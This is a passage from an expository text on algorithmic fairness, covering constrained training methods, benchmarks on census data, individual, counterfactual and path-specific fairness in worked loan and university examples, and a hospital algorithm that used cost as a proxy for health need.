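In the loan example, suppose M = 1, η = 2, no violation is allowed, and the rule can use group membership. In round 1 the multipliers on the four constraints are equal and cancel out, so training returns the ordinary rule, which approves the high applicants. Group A's approval rate is 0.2 above the overall rate of 0.6, and group B's is 0.2 below it. The totals for "A too high" and "B too low" therefore rise to 0.4, and the other two fall to −0.4.

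In round 2 these totals give λ_A = 0.154 and λ_B = −0.154. Each group is half the population, so these values add 0.31 to the expected loss from approving anyone in A and subtract 0.31 for anyone in B. For a high applicant in A, the expected loss from approval is 0.2 + 0.31 = 0.51, still below the 0.8 for refusal. For a low applicant in B, it is 0.8 − 0.31 = 0.49, still above the 0.2 for refusal. The rule does not change, so λ_A and λ_B move further from zero again.

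Ordinary software can do this training if it accepts weighted data. The costs in round 2 are equivalent to a weight of 1.31 for people in A who defaulted and people in B who repaid, and 0.69 for everyone else.

| Round | λ_A | Rule that training returns | Approval rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Approve high applicants | 80%, 40% |
| 2 | 0.15 | Approve high applicants | 80%, 40% |
| 3 | 0.28 | Approve high applicants | 80%, 40% |
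| 4 | 0.37 | Approve all of B, none of A | 0%, 100% |
| 5 | 0.08 | Approve high applicants | 80%, 40% |
| 6 | 0.22 | Approve high applicants | 80%, 40% |
| 7 | 0.33 | Approve all of B, none of A | 0%, 100% |

The rule flips whenever λ_A exceeds 0.3, the value at which the fixed penalty in the first section switched from leaving the whole gap to removing it. A fixed penalty can produce only one of the two rules, whereas the game mixes them. After seven rounds, the average rule approves 57% of each group and is right 68% of the time, the best accuracy possible under exact parity.

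A bank would find this rule hard to defend, though, because group alone would determine the decision for two applicants in seven. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two scores. With many scores, the rules in the mixture can be much more alike. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version without randomness, which tries a grid of penalty weights and keeps the single rule with the best compromise. It is practical only for a few groups. With four groups, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

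The randomised rule's error is provably at most 2ν above the best possible, and the rule breaks each constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/M more than allowed, plus sampling error in both cases. The sampling error in a constraint depends on the size of the group it concerns, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration or predictive parity, because these compare people who received the same score or decision, and training changes who those people are.

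Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, the COMPAS data, US bar examination results and a Dutch census. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat every alternative they tried. One alternative was the correction after training described in the previous section, which sometimes had higher error at a similar disparity.

### Constraints in neural networks

A neural network usually learns from a small random batch of records at a time. A batch may contain only a few members of a small group, so it gives a very noisy estimate of any gap between groups. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) found no existing algorithm with guarantees for this setting, so they compared several in practice. They used recent census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. In these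 records, 31% of the white group and 21% of the non-white group had high incomes.

The constraint limits the difference between the two groups' average losses, which has a gradient. The "switching" algorithm checks the constraint on a batch at each step, then reduces the loss if the constraint holds and the violation if it doesn't. The two augmented Lagrangian methods raise a weight on violations, much as in the game above, and add a squared penalty. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to choose a direction. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. Disparity is the average distance of the groups' rates from their common mean. For error rates, it is also averaged over people with high and low incomes.

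| Training method | Disparity in approval rates | Disparity in error rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Penalty on the accuracy gap | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Switching | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |

Kliachkin and colleagues report that the switching algorithm satisfied the constraint best, but its disparities in approval and error rates were no smaller than those of a model trained without any constraint. This is the same surrogate failure as in the twenty-applicant example, here in real data. Equal average losses mean that the model fits both groups about equally well, but it can still approve them at different rates.

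The plain augmented Lagrangian method reduced the disparity in approval rates the most but had the highest error. It also more than tripled the disparity in how often people with the same prediction actually had a high income, from 0.061 to 0.221. Checking only the training data would not have revealed this increase, because there the disparity was slightly lower than without a constraint (0.057 against 0.065).

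In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status in Virginia, a well-chosen penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, but it took preliminary runs to find, and the results were sensitive to the weight. These drawbacks support Ramirez and colleagues' case for constraints.

### Replacing the Adult data

Ding and colleagues found the survey behind the Adult dataset and rebuilt a slightly larger version with actual incomes, which let them test how much earlier results depended on the $50,000 cut-off. That was a high income in 1994, when 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would therefore have been right for 89% of them. A standard model is more accurate for Black people (91%) and women (93%) than overall (85%), although models often do worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

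Ding and colleagues then varied the income cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000 and applied three fairness methods. One transforms the data, one is the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, and one applies a correction after training. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, which is close to the median income, than near $50,000. Many papers that reported a small loss of accuracy on Adult may therefore have done so because of its cut-off.

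As a replacement, they built five tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Each task covers every state and the years 2014 to 2018. The figures below are for the whole country in 2018. The third column shows the accuracy of predicting the more common answer for everyone, and the last column shows the accuracy of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

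| What the model predicts | People | Same answer for all | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance, among people on low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

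The income task keeps the old cut-off for comparison, but the cut-off is less extreme in the 2018 data, where about 37% of people earned more. The same fairness method had very different effects in different states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair when used in another. Larger data sets did not reliably shrink the disparities. A designer also has to choose whether to equalise rates across the country or within each state, and Ding and colleagues found that the two choices give significantly different results.

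### Are training-time methods better than a simple correction?

By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on correction after training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that most such comparisons made two mistakes. (Hardt is also a co-author of the correction method.)

One mistake was to compare methods at different levels of strictness. Researchers usually applied the correction so that error rates were exactly equal, while the rival method left a gap and so lost less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of the correction that allows any chosen gap. The other mistake was to start from different models. If a rival method produces a better score, its advantage may have nothing to do with how it handles fairness.

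"Unprocessing" deals with the second problem. It takes the score of a model trained for fairness and chooses a separate cut-off for each group to maximise accuracy, without the fairness constraint. Suppose a new method gives the bank in the loan example a rule that satisfies equalized odds with 73% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the corrected score. If unprocessing raises the new model's accuracy to 83%, compared with 80% for the bank's own score, the new model's score is better. The bank should then compare the new rule with a correction of that better score.

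Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 settings, using the five census tasks and a survey of medical spending. Each setting had 20 kinds of training: four standard models and 16 combinations of a model with a fairness method, including the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. They trained each kind 50 times with different random settings. In each setting, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate one regardless of fairness, and corrected it to every level of equalized odds in steps of 0.01.

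On test data, the corrected versions of that one model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity. Among the fairness methods, the reduction and a constrained form of gradient boosting did best, and methods that transform the data did poorly. The reduction took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training, possibly because they used more computing power.

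This fits the earlier result of Hardt and colleagues that correction loses little when the score is nearly optimal. Gradient boosting probably produces nearly optimal scores on tables of census data. Mathematicians have constructed cases where correction does badly, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. Their finding may not carry over to images or text, which they did not test. It concerns error rates and covers only methods with usable public code.

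The most important limit is legal, since a bank that may not use group membership when it lends cannot apply group-specific cut-offs. The reduction and the covariance constraint are still useful to such a bank because they need group membership only during training. If a bank may use group membership, it should start with the best available score and correct it, then adopt a more elaborate method only if it does better than that baseline.

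### Estimating the frontier from finite data

All these comparisons use a curve of accuracy against disparity. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, summarised such curves with a "price of fairness", which is the lowest error a model can have when its unfairness is at most a fraction α of the original level, divided by the lowest error without that limit. In the loan example, halving the gap raises the error from 20% to 26%, so the price of fairness is 1.3, though Berk and colleagues measured squared error and a different kind of unfairness. They found no general pattern across six data sets. The price ranged from mild in the COMPAS data to steadily rising in data on law students.

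A curve drawn from trained models shows only what those models achieved. A better method might lie well below it, so the curve can make the trade-off look worse than it is. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, instead solve a convex problem over the counts of right and wrong decisions to calculate the best trade-off a particular model allows. They also propose a matching method that retrains only the last layer of a network and adds a separate constant for each group. Adding a constant to a group's score has the same effect as moving its cut-off, so this method partly resembles the correction that Cruz and Hardt favour.

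Sharma and colleagues estimate the best trade-off any rule could achieve. Their method needs only each person's group and a "soft label" c, which is the probability of the good outcome. Approving a person adds 1 − c to the expected error, and refusing them adds c. For a given penalty weight λ, the threshold formula from the first section determines whom the best rule approves, and the error and the gap can then be calculated by averaging. The algorithm searches for the λ that produces the desired gap. For demographic parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population.

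Averages over a sample have sampling error. To guarantee an estimated error rate within ε of the truth, except with probability q, the theorem asks for at least

(18/ε²) × ln(6/q)

people, and a separate sample to estimate the thresholds. For an error of one percentage point and q = 5%, that is about 860,000 people. The whole of Adult would guarantee only about four points, which is more than the difference between many published methods. The guarantee allows for the worst case, and in five repeated runs the estimates varied less than those of the other methods that Sharma and colleagues tried.

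A larger problem on Adult is the source of the soft labels. Nobody knows a person's true probability of earning more than $50,000, so Sharma and colleagues took the probabilities from a logistic regression. The estimated limit then inherits that model's mistakes. If the true probability is 0.8 and the model says 0.9, the estimated minimum error is 10% instead of 20%. Their curve lay below those of all but one of the other methods, which is what a true limit would do, but overconfident probabilities could produce the same picture. (The exception optimises a different lower bound.)

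Training on a finite sample also affects how errors are divided between groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a linear model that makes predictions for two groups, and defines unfairness as the difference between their prediction errors. The designer picks a point on the frontier by choosing how much weight to give each group's error. A model fitted to a sample misses that point, which can raise one group's error and lower the other's. The designer may then believe that both groups count equally when the fitted model in effect favours one.

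Fallah and colleagues also work out whom to sample. If the designer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, as a lender with files on all its applicants might, it is best to collect more outcomes from the group that has more weight in the objective and is harder to estimate. If the designer does not know these distributions and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, the samples should be closer to equal in size, even when one group matters more to the objective. Over the whole frontier, the gap between the intended and the achieved errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. With 40,000 records from one group and 400 from the other, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so doubling the larger sample would barely help. Another 1,200 records from the smaller group would roughly halve the uncertainty.

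## A simulated university and definitions based on individuals and causes

The criteria so far compare averages between groups, so a rule can satisfy them while treating particular people badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the best ones, which demographic parity allows. Individual fairness compares each person with similar people, and counterfactual fairness compares how the institution treated a person with how it would have treated them had they belonged to another group.

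### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork and colleagues start from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which runs from 0 (alike for the purpose of this decision) to 1 (completely different). A rule M gives each person a probability of approval. It is individually fair if

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how much the treatment of two people can differ, based on how different they are. At least one rule always meets the condition, namely the rule that gives everyone the same probability. The institution looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. The loss and the limits are linear in the probabilities, so finding this rule is a linear programme, like the correction for credit scores.

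Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply for loans and will repay with probabilities 80%, 45% and 20%. A regulator has set the distances at 0.3 between Ana and Ben, 0.4 between Ben and Carla, and 0.7 between Ana and Carla. Writing a, b and c for their chances of approval, the bank minimises the expected number of wrong decisions:

1.45 − 0.6a + 0.1b + 0.6c

subject to |a − b| ≤ 0.3, |b − c| ≤ 0.4 and |a − c| ≤ 0.7

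Without the limits, the bank would approve Ana and refuse the other two. With the limits, approving Ana for certain would mean giving Ben at least a 70% chance of approval and Carla at least 30%. Lowering all three chances by the same amount keeps the differences within the limits and slightly reduces the expected errors, so the bank does this until Carla's chance reaches zero.

| | No constraint | Ana and Ben 0.3 apart | Ana and Ben 0 apart |
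|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of a loan | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Ben's chance | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Carla's chance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected wrong decisions | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.10 |

In the last column, the regulator decides that Ana and Ben are alike and places both at a distance of 0.7 from Carla. Ben's chance rises from 40% to 70%, although nothing in the bank's records has changed.

Individual fairness can leave large gaps between groups. In the loan example from the first section, suppose the distance is 1 between a high and a low applicant and 0 between two applicants of the same type. The bank's original rule is individually fair, despite its 40-point gap in approval rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap such a rule can leave equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move to make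 the group match the other. To match A, 40% of B would have to change from low to high applicants, each moving a distance of 1, so the gap can be at most 40 points. If high and low applicants were only 0.5 apart, it could be at most 20 points.

For institutions that also want parity, Dwork and colleagues keep the condition within each group and relax it between groups. Their method matches each member of the disadvantaged group to similar members of the other group, at random where necessary, and treats that person as it treats the match. In the loan example, every high applicant in B counts as a high applicant in A, and each low applicant in B has a two-thirds chance of doing so. The bank therefore approves 200 of B's low applicants at random. This is the parity rule from the first section, and it has the same accuracy of 68%.

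### Who supplies the distances?

Someone has to decide how far apart Ana and Ben are. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that this is not simple for policymakers, and that people who are similar in one context may not be in another. Dwork and colleagues call it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. This difficulty has also limited the use of individual fairness. In 2026, Benítez-Peña and colleagues still found it less common in deployed systems than group criteria.

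Dwork and colleagues reply that institutions already use such measures. A lender that relies on credit scores has decided which applicants are alike, usually without public discussion. Dwork and colleagues want a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distances, publish them and keep refining them. Machine learning could supply distances within a group, while people who know the field judge how members of different groups compare. A panel of experts could also rate a limited number of pairs and have an algorithm estimate the rest. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe more recent work that learns similarity from data or derives it from a causal model.

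Learning the distances from data helps least with the distances people disagree about most. If Ana and Ben belong to different groups, people will dispute how far apart they are, and a measure learned from past decisions may repeat the bias in those decisions. Publishing the measure is better because somebody must choose it, as with Darlington's k, and others can challenge that choice only if they can see it.

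### What would have happened in another group

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a causal model in place of a similarity measure. It compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where they had belonged to a different group from the start, and where everything that group membership influences had changed accordingly.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Arrows run from causes to effects:

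group → preference for red cars ← aggressive driving → accidents

Members of one group are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars. An insurer can see a car's color but not its driver's aggression, so it is tempted to charge more to insure red cars.

To put numbers on this, let S be the group (0 or 1), U the driver's aggressiveness and X the preference for red, with X = S + U. Take a driver with S = 1 and X = 3. Checking a rule for fairness takes three steps:

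1. Infer the hidden trait from what is known: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the group to S = 0.
3. Recalculate everything the group influences: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

A premium proportional to X is unfair because it would fall by a third if this driver had belonged to the other group. A premium based on X − S would not change, so it is fair. The insurer therefore needs to know the driver's group to remove its influence, and deleting that column from the data would make the premium unfair.

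In general, a decision D is counterfactually fair if, for every alternative group s′,

P(D = 1 with S set to s′ ∣ X = x, S = s) = P(D = 1 ∣ X = x, S = s)

Both sides describe a person with actual features x and actual group s. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a simpler version that changes the group and leaves all other features as they are. This version is much weaker because any rule that ignores the group column satisfies it, including a premium based on X alone. Tests that swap only the name on an application have a similar limitation.

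The easiest way to satisfy the full definition is to use only features that the group does not influence, directly or indirectly, but often there are few or none. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students, using entrance test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influence both, which ruled out every available feature. They then tried two stronger assumptions. One was that a hidden trait, "knowledge", affects all the scores and is independent of race and sex, so a model can infer it. The other was that race and sex add a fixed amount to each score, so a model can subtract this amount and use the remainder.

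| Information used | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Scores only | 0.894 |
| Scores minus the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The counterfactually fair predictors raised the error by 5% to 6%. The remainders average zero in every racial group, so a linear prediction from them has the same average in each group. In this case the method comes close to demographic parity.

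Nobody can fully test the causal model, which is a serious problem. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not generally identify the right one. They advise treating any model as provisional and have proposed a way to enforce approximate fairness under several rival models at once. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that ideas of fairness can mislead if they conflict with the real causal relationships. This warning also applies to counterfactual fairness when its model is wrong.

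Some statisticians also doubt that race can be a cause, since nobody can intervene to change it. Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many narrower changes. Researchers can make some of these, for example by randomising the names on job applications.

### Forbidding only some paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of group on the decision, even influences that many people would accept. Path-specific fairness rules out only those that run along chosen paths in the causal diagram. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate it with an imaginary university. The diagram has these arrows:

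race → educational opportunities → preparation → test score → admission

educational opportunities → test score

race → admission

preparation → graduation ← admission

The university sees only race and test score. It may accept the influence of race that passes through preparation, because preparation affects whether a student graduates. It may object to the direct path from opportunities to the test score, which could reflect access to coaching or a culturally biased test.

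In the simulation, opportunities (E) average 1 in one group and 0 in the target group, whose numbers the university would like to raise. Preparation (M) equals E plus a random amount. The test score is

50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + a random amount

An applicant from the target group with E = 0, M = 1 and no luck on the day scores 54. In the other group she would have had E = 1. If this change acts only along the direct path to the test, M stays at 1 and she scores 59. If it acts along every path, M rises to 2 and she scores 64. Under path-specific fairness, 5 of the 10 lost points are illegitimate, while under counterfactual fairness all 10 are.

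### What each definition makes the university do

The simulated university has 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group, and can admit half. It maximises the expected number of graduates among those it admits, plus λ = ¼ for each student admitted from the target group. This is Darlington's adjusted criterion from 1971, with λ in place of k. Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy under each of five definitions.

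| Definition | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Across groups, the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Across groups, the admission rate of those who would graduate if admitted, and of those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Across groups, the admission rate of applicants who have the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected, and who share certain chosen features |
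| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant's chance of admission in the actual world and with a different race |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, with race changed only along the path from opportunities straight to the test |

In all five cases, another policy would have given the university both more graduates and more students from the target group. The last two definitions had the most drastic effect, because they turned admission into a lottery in which everyone had a 50% chance.

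The lottery follows from considering the applicant with the highest chance of admission. With a different race, this person could have had any test score, and fairness requires their average chance over those scores to equal the highest chance. No score can have a higher chance, so every score in the other group must have that chance. Every applicant in the first group would also have had some score in the other group, so fairness requires them all to have the same chance too.

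The simulation's equations can be used to estimate how much the university loses by using the lottery. The lottery admits about 16,700 students from the target group, and about 31,000 of all admitted students graduate. If the university instead admitted the best-scoring 55% of the target group and the best-scoring 47.5% of the other group, it would admit about 18,300 students from the target group, and about 38,000 of all admitted students would graduate.

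The argument holds only if race affects different applicants' scores by different amounts. If race shifted every score by the same amount, the university could satisfy counterfactual fairness with two cut-offs that differ by that amount. Kusner and colleagues made this assumption when they subtracted fixed effects from the law students' scores, which is why they got a usable predictor. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. That is plausible, but the choice between a lottery and two cut-offs then depends on an assumption about counterfactual scores that no one can confirm from admissions records.

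The claim that everyone must have the same chance of admission also seems too strong for path-specific fairness. In the argument, the race that the university sees changes along with the test score, but the chosen path does not include the direct link from race to admission. If the university still sees the applicant's actual race, the definition only requires equal chances within each racial group, and the university could run a separate lottery for each group. These lotteries would still ignore test scores, so a better policy would still exist.

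### The theorem and its assumptions

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the result extends well beyond their simulation. Under their assumptions, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) is "strongly Pareto dominated". This means that some other policy within the same limit on admissions is better in the eyes of every stakeholder. The assumptions are:

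- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group. They may disagree about how much weight to give to diversity.
- Each group includes some applicants worth admitting.
- Applicants' values to the university are spread continuously, with no large clusters at a single value.
- For conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, the features that the definition holds fixed take a finite number of values, and each group has members at several of them.

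The result then holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants. Exceptions exist, but they are as unlikely as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy nobody could improve on must use a cut-off within each group. Otherwise, the university could replace a weaker student with a stronger applicant from the same group, and everyone would approve. With two groups there are two cut-offs, but the number of places fixes one once the other is chosen. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. The university can choose the remaining cut-off to satisfy one condition, but the other would then hold only by coincidence.

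Counterfactual predictive parity imposes only one condition, so an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues show that no undominated policy can do so in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate, including in their simulation.

The theorem does not quantify how much better the alternative is. It also covers only exact equality, so a university that tolerated a gap of a few points might find good cut-offs within that limit. The theorem does not apply to the loan example, because the applicants there cluster at two scores.

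### Optimising outcomes directly

If parity conditions can make everyone worse off by their own standards, an institution might do better to state its goals and pursue them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) made an early version of this case in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They recommended estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sensitive attributes if they help, and then treating "similarly risky people similarly". For example, women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose. Wisconsin and other places use separate tools for women and men for this reason.

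An expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) distinguishes cases by how far people agree about the goal. In diabetes screening, there is effectively no limit on the number of tests, and most people agree on what makes a test worthwhile, so a clinic can test everyone whose risk is high enough to justify the inconvenience. A university has a limited number of places and must decide how much academic preparation it would give up for diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues want it to make that choice explicitly, because a parity condition fixes the tradeoff without making it visible. They are also concerned about legislation such as a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

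This approach has its own practical problems. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that an institution must estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people prefer.

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, offer a compromise that keeps a constraint but applies it to people's welfare. They ask which model someone would choose without knowing which of the affected people they would be. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. A test of equality alone favours the first, although four of the five people do better under the second and the other loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues score a model by the average of bᵅ, where b is a person's benefit and α lies between 0 and 1. A smaller α gives more weight to people with low benefits. With α = ½, the first model scores 0.89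 and the second 1.00. The designer then minimises prediction error subject to a minimum score. This avoids rewarding levelling down, but someone still has to choose α and decide what counts as a benefit.

### Fairness as a limit on means

People who see fairness as a limit on how an institution may treat someone can accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. A court that refuses to hear confessions obtained by torture will convict fewer guilty people, but few would call that a reason to allow such confessions. The theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues covers stakeholders who care about graduation and diversity and differ only in how they weigh them, so it doesn't show that someone who thinks it wrong to treat applicants differently because of race would prefer the alternative policy.

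US law sets such a limit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, although they may consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life. A US college therefore could not use the policy that admits 55% of one group and 47.5% of the other. The simulated university would face a trade-off, because ranking everyone by test score alone would produce more graduates than the lottery but admit fewer students from the target group.

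Distrust of institutions is another reason to want a limit. Dwork and colleagues designed their condition to hold without any knowledge of, or trust in, the firm making the decisions. Optimising stated goals protects people only if the institution states its real goals and pursues them competently. Kusner and colleagues add that a rule with no average effect of race could still discriminate strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half.

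These replies defend some definitions better than others. When a policy violates individual or counterfactual fairness, a person can object to their own treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds compares admission rates, so it is harder to defend as a limit on how a university pursues its goals when another policy would admit more of the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates. The lottery is also hard to defend, because hardly anyone who objects to racial bias in admissions wants a university to ignore applicants' preparation. Defenders of counterfactual fairness could require equal treatment only on average among applicants who share a few chosen features, and the proof that a lottery is required would then not apply. Nilforoshan and colleagues find that such policies are typically still dominated, so a university that adopts one needs to justify the limit on grounds other than its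 results.

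## Hospital care, property tax and faulty records

One premise of the argument about the simulated university is that an institution can measure what it cares about, such as who would graduate. Real records often contain something easier to measure instead. If the recorded label is a less accurate measure of the true target for one group than for another, a rule can fit the records well and still make bad decisions about the first group.

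### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

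The true target was a patient's need for care, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical costs. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

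The score was close to calibrated for cost, so an auditor who checked it against its own label would have passed it. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because hospitals and insurers spent less on them. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and lower trust in the health system.

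To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have.

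In a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label. They trained new models in the same way, without using race, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs that this 3% accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The new label nearly doubled the share of Black patients without any fairness constraint. A developer who measured accuracy by cost would have judged the second model worse, since it found fewer of the expensive patients. A third model, which predicted only the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, fell between the two in its share of Black patients.

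The number of illnesses is also an imperfect label, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

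### How a good fit can mislead

The hospital could replace its label because it had other data on health. A fairness constraint can help an institution that lacks such data. Suppose a company trains 1,000 people, and supervisors record who succeeds. They record group A's results correctly but list half of group B's successes as failures.

| | People | Actual successes | Recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|
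| Group A, high | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Group A, low | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, high | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| Group B, low | 200 | 40 | 20 |

The groups are equally able, and the best rule would accept the high applicants from both. But in the records only 40% of B's high applicants succeed, so the rule that best fits the records rejects everyone in B. It matches 760 of the 1,000 recorded outcomes but only 620 of the actual ones.

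Demographic parity rules this out, because to reject all of B the company would also have to reject all of A, which would match 180 fewer recorded outcomes in A. Accepting B's high applicants would match only 60 fewer in B. The optimiser therefore accepts the high applicants in both groups, which is the best rule for the actual outcomes.

| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy if half of B's successes are missing | True accuracy if the records are right |
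|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, no constraint | 76% | 62% | 76% |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Equalized odds | 65% | 75% | 65% |

The last column describes a second company with identical records, where only 40% of B's high applicants and 10% of its low ones actually succeed. For this company, parity means accepting 180 people who will fail to gain 120 who will succeed. The loan example from the first section is similar, because group B's lower repayment rate there is real, and parity reduces true accuracy from 80% to 68%.

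Nothing in the records distinguishes the two companies, and more records of the same kind would only make the 40% estimate more precise. Biased supervisors or a real difference could explain why high applicants do so much worse in B than in A, so the gap alone does not show bias. To find out which explanation is right, the company would need other evidence, such as a second assessment by people who do not know the trainees' group.

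### When a constraint finds the right rule

Blum and Stangl work out how bad the records can be before equal opportunity stops working. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the ideal rule and ν the share of B's successes that the records list as failures. If nobody is missing from the records, the main condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The left-hand side is the ideal rule's lead over rejecting everyone, measured in correct decisions per person the ideal rule accepts. The first term is what the ideal rule gains on group A's records, and the second is what it gains or loses on B's. In the example, r = 0.5, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, which gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The ideal rule accepts 600 people, so its lead on the records is 120 correct decisions (700 against 580). A similar condition, which always holds here, ensures the ideal rule beats accepting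 everyone.

The lead disappears at ν = 0.75, and if supervisors hid more than three-quarters of B's successes, the best fit under equal opportunity would be to reject everyone in both groups. A smaller group B is easier to protect because group A's accurate records then count for more. Blum and Stangl show that if B makes up at most a third of the population and the ideal rule errs less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity recovers that rule unless all of B's successes are mislabelled.

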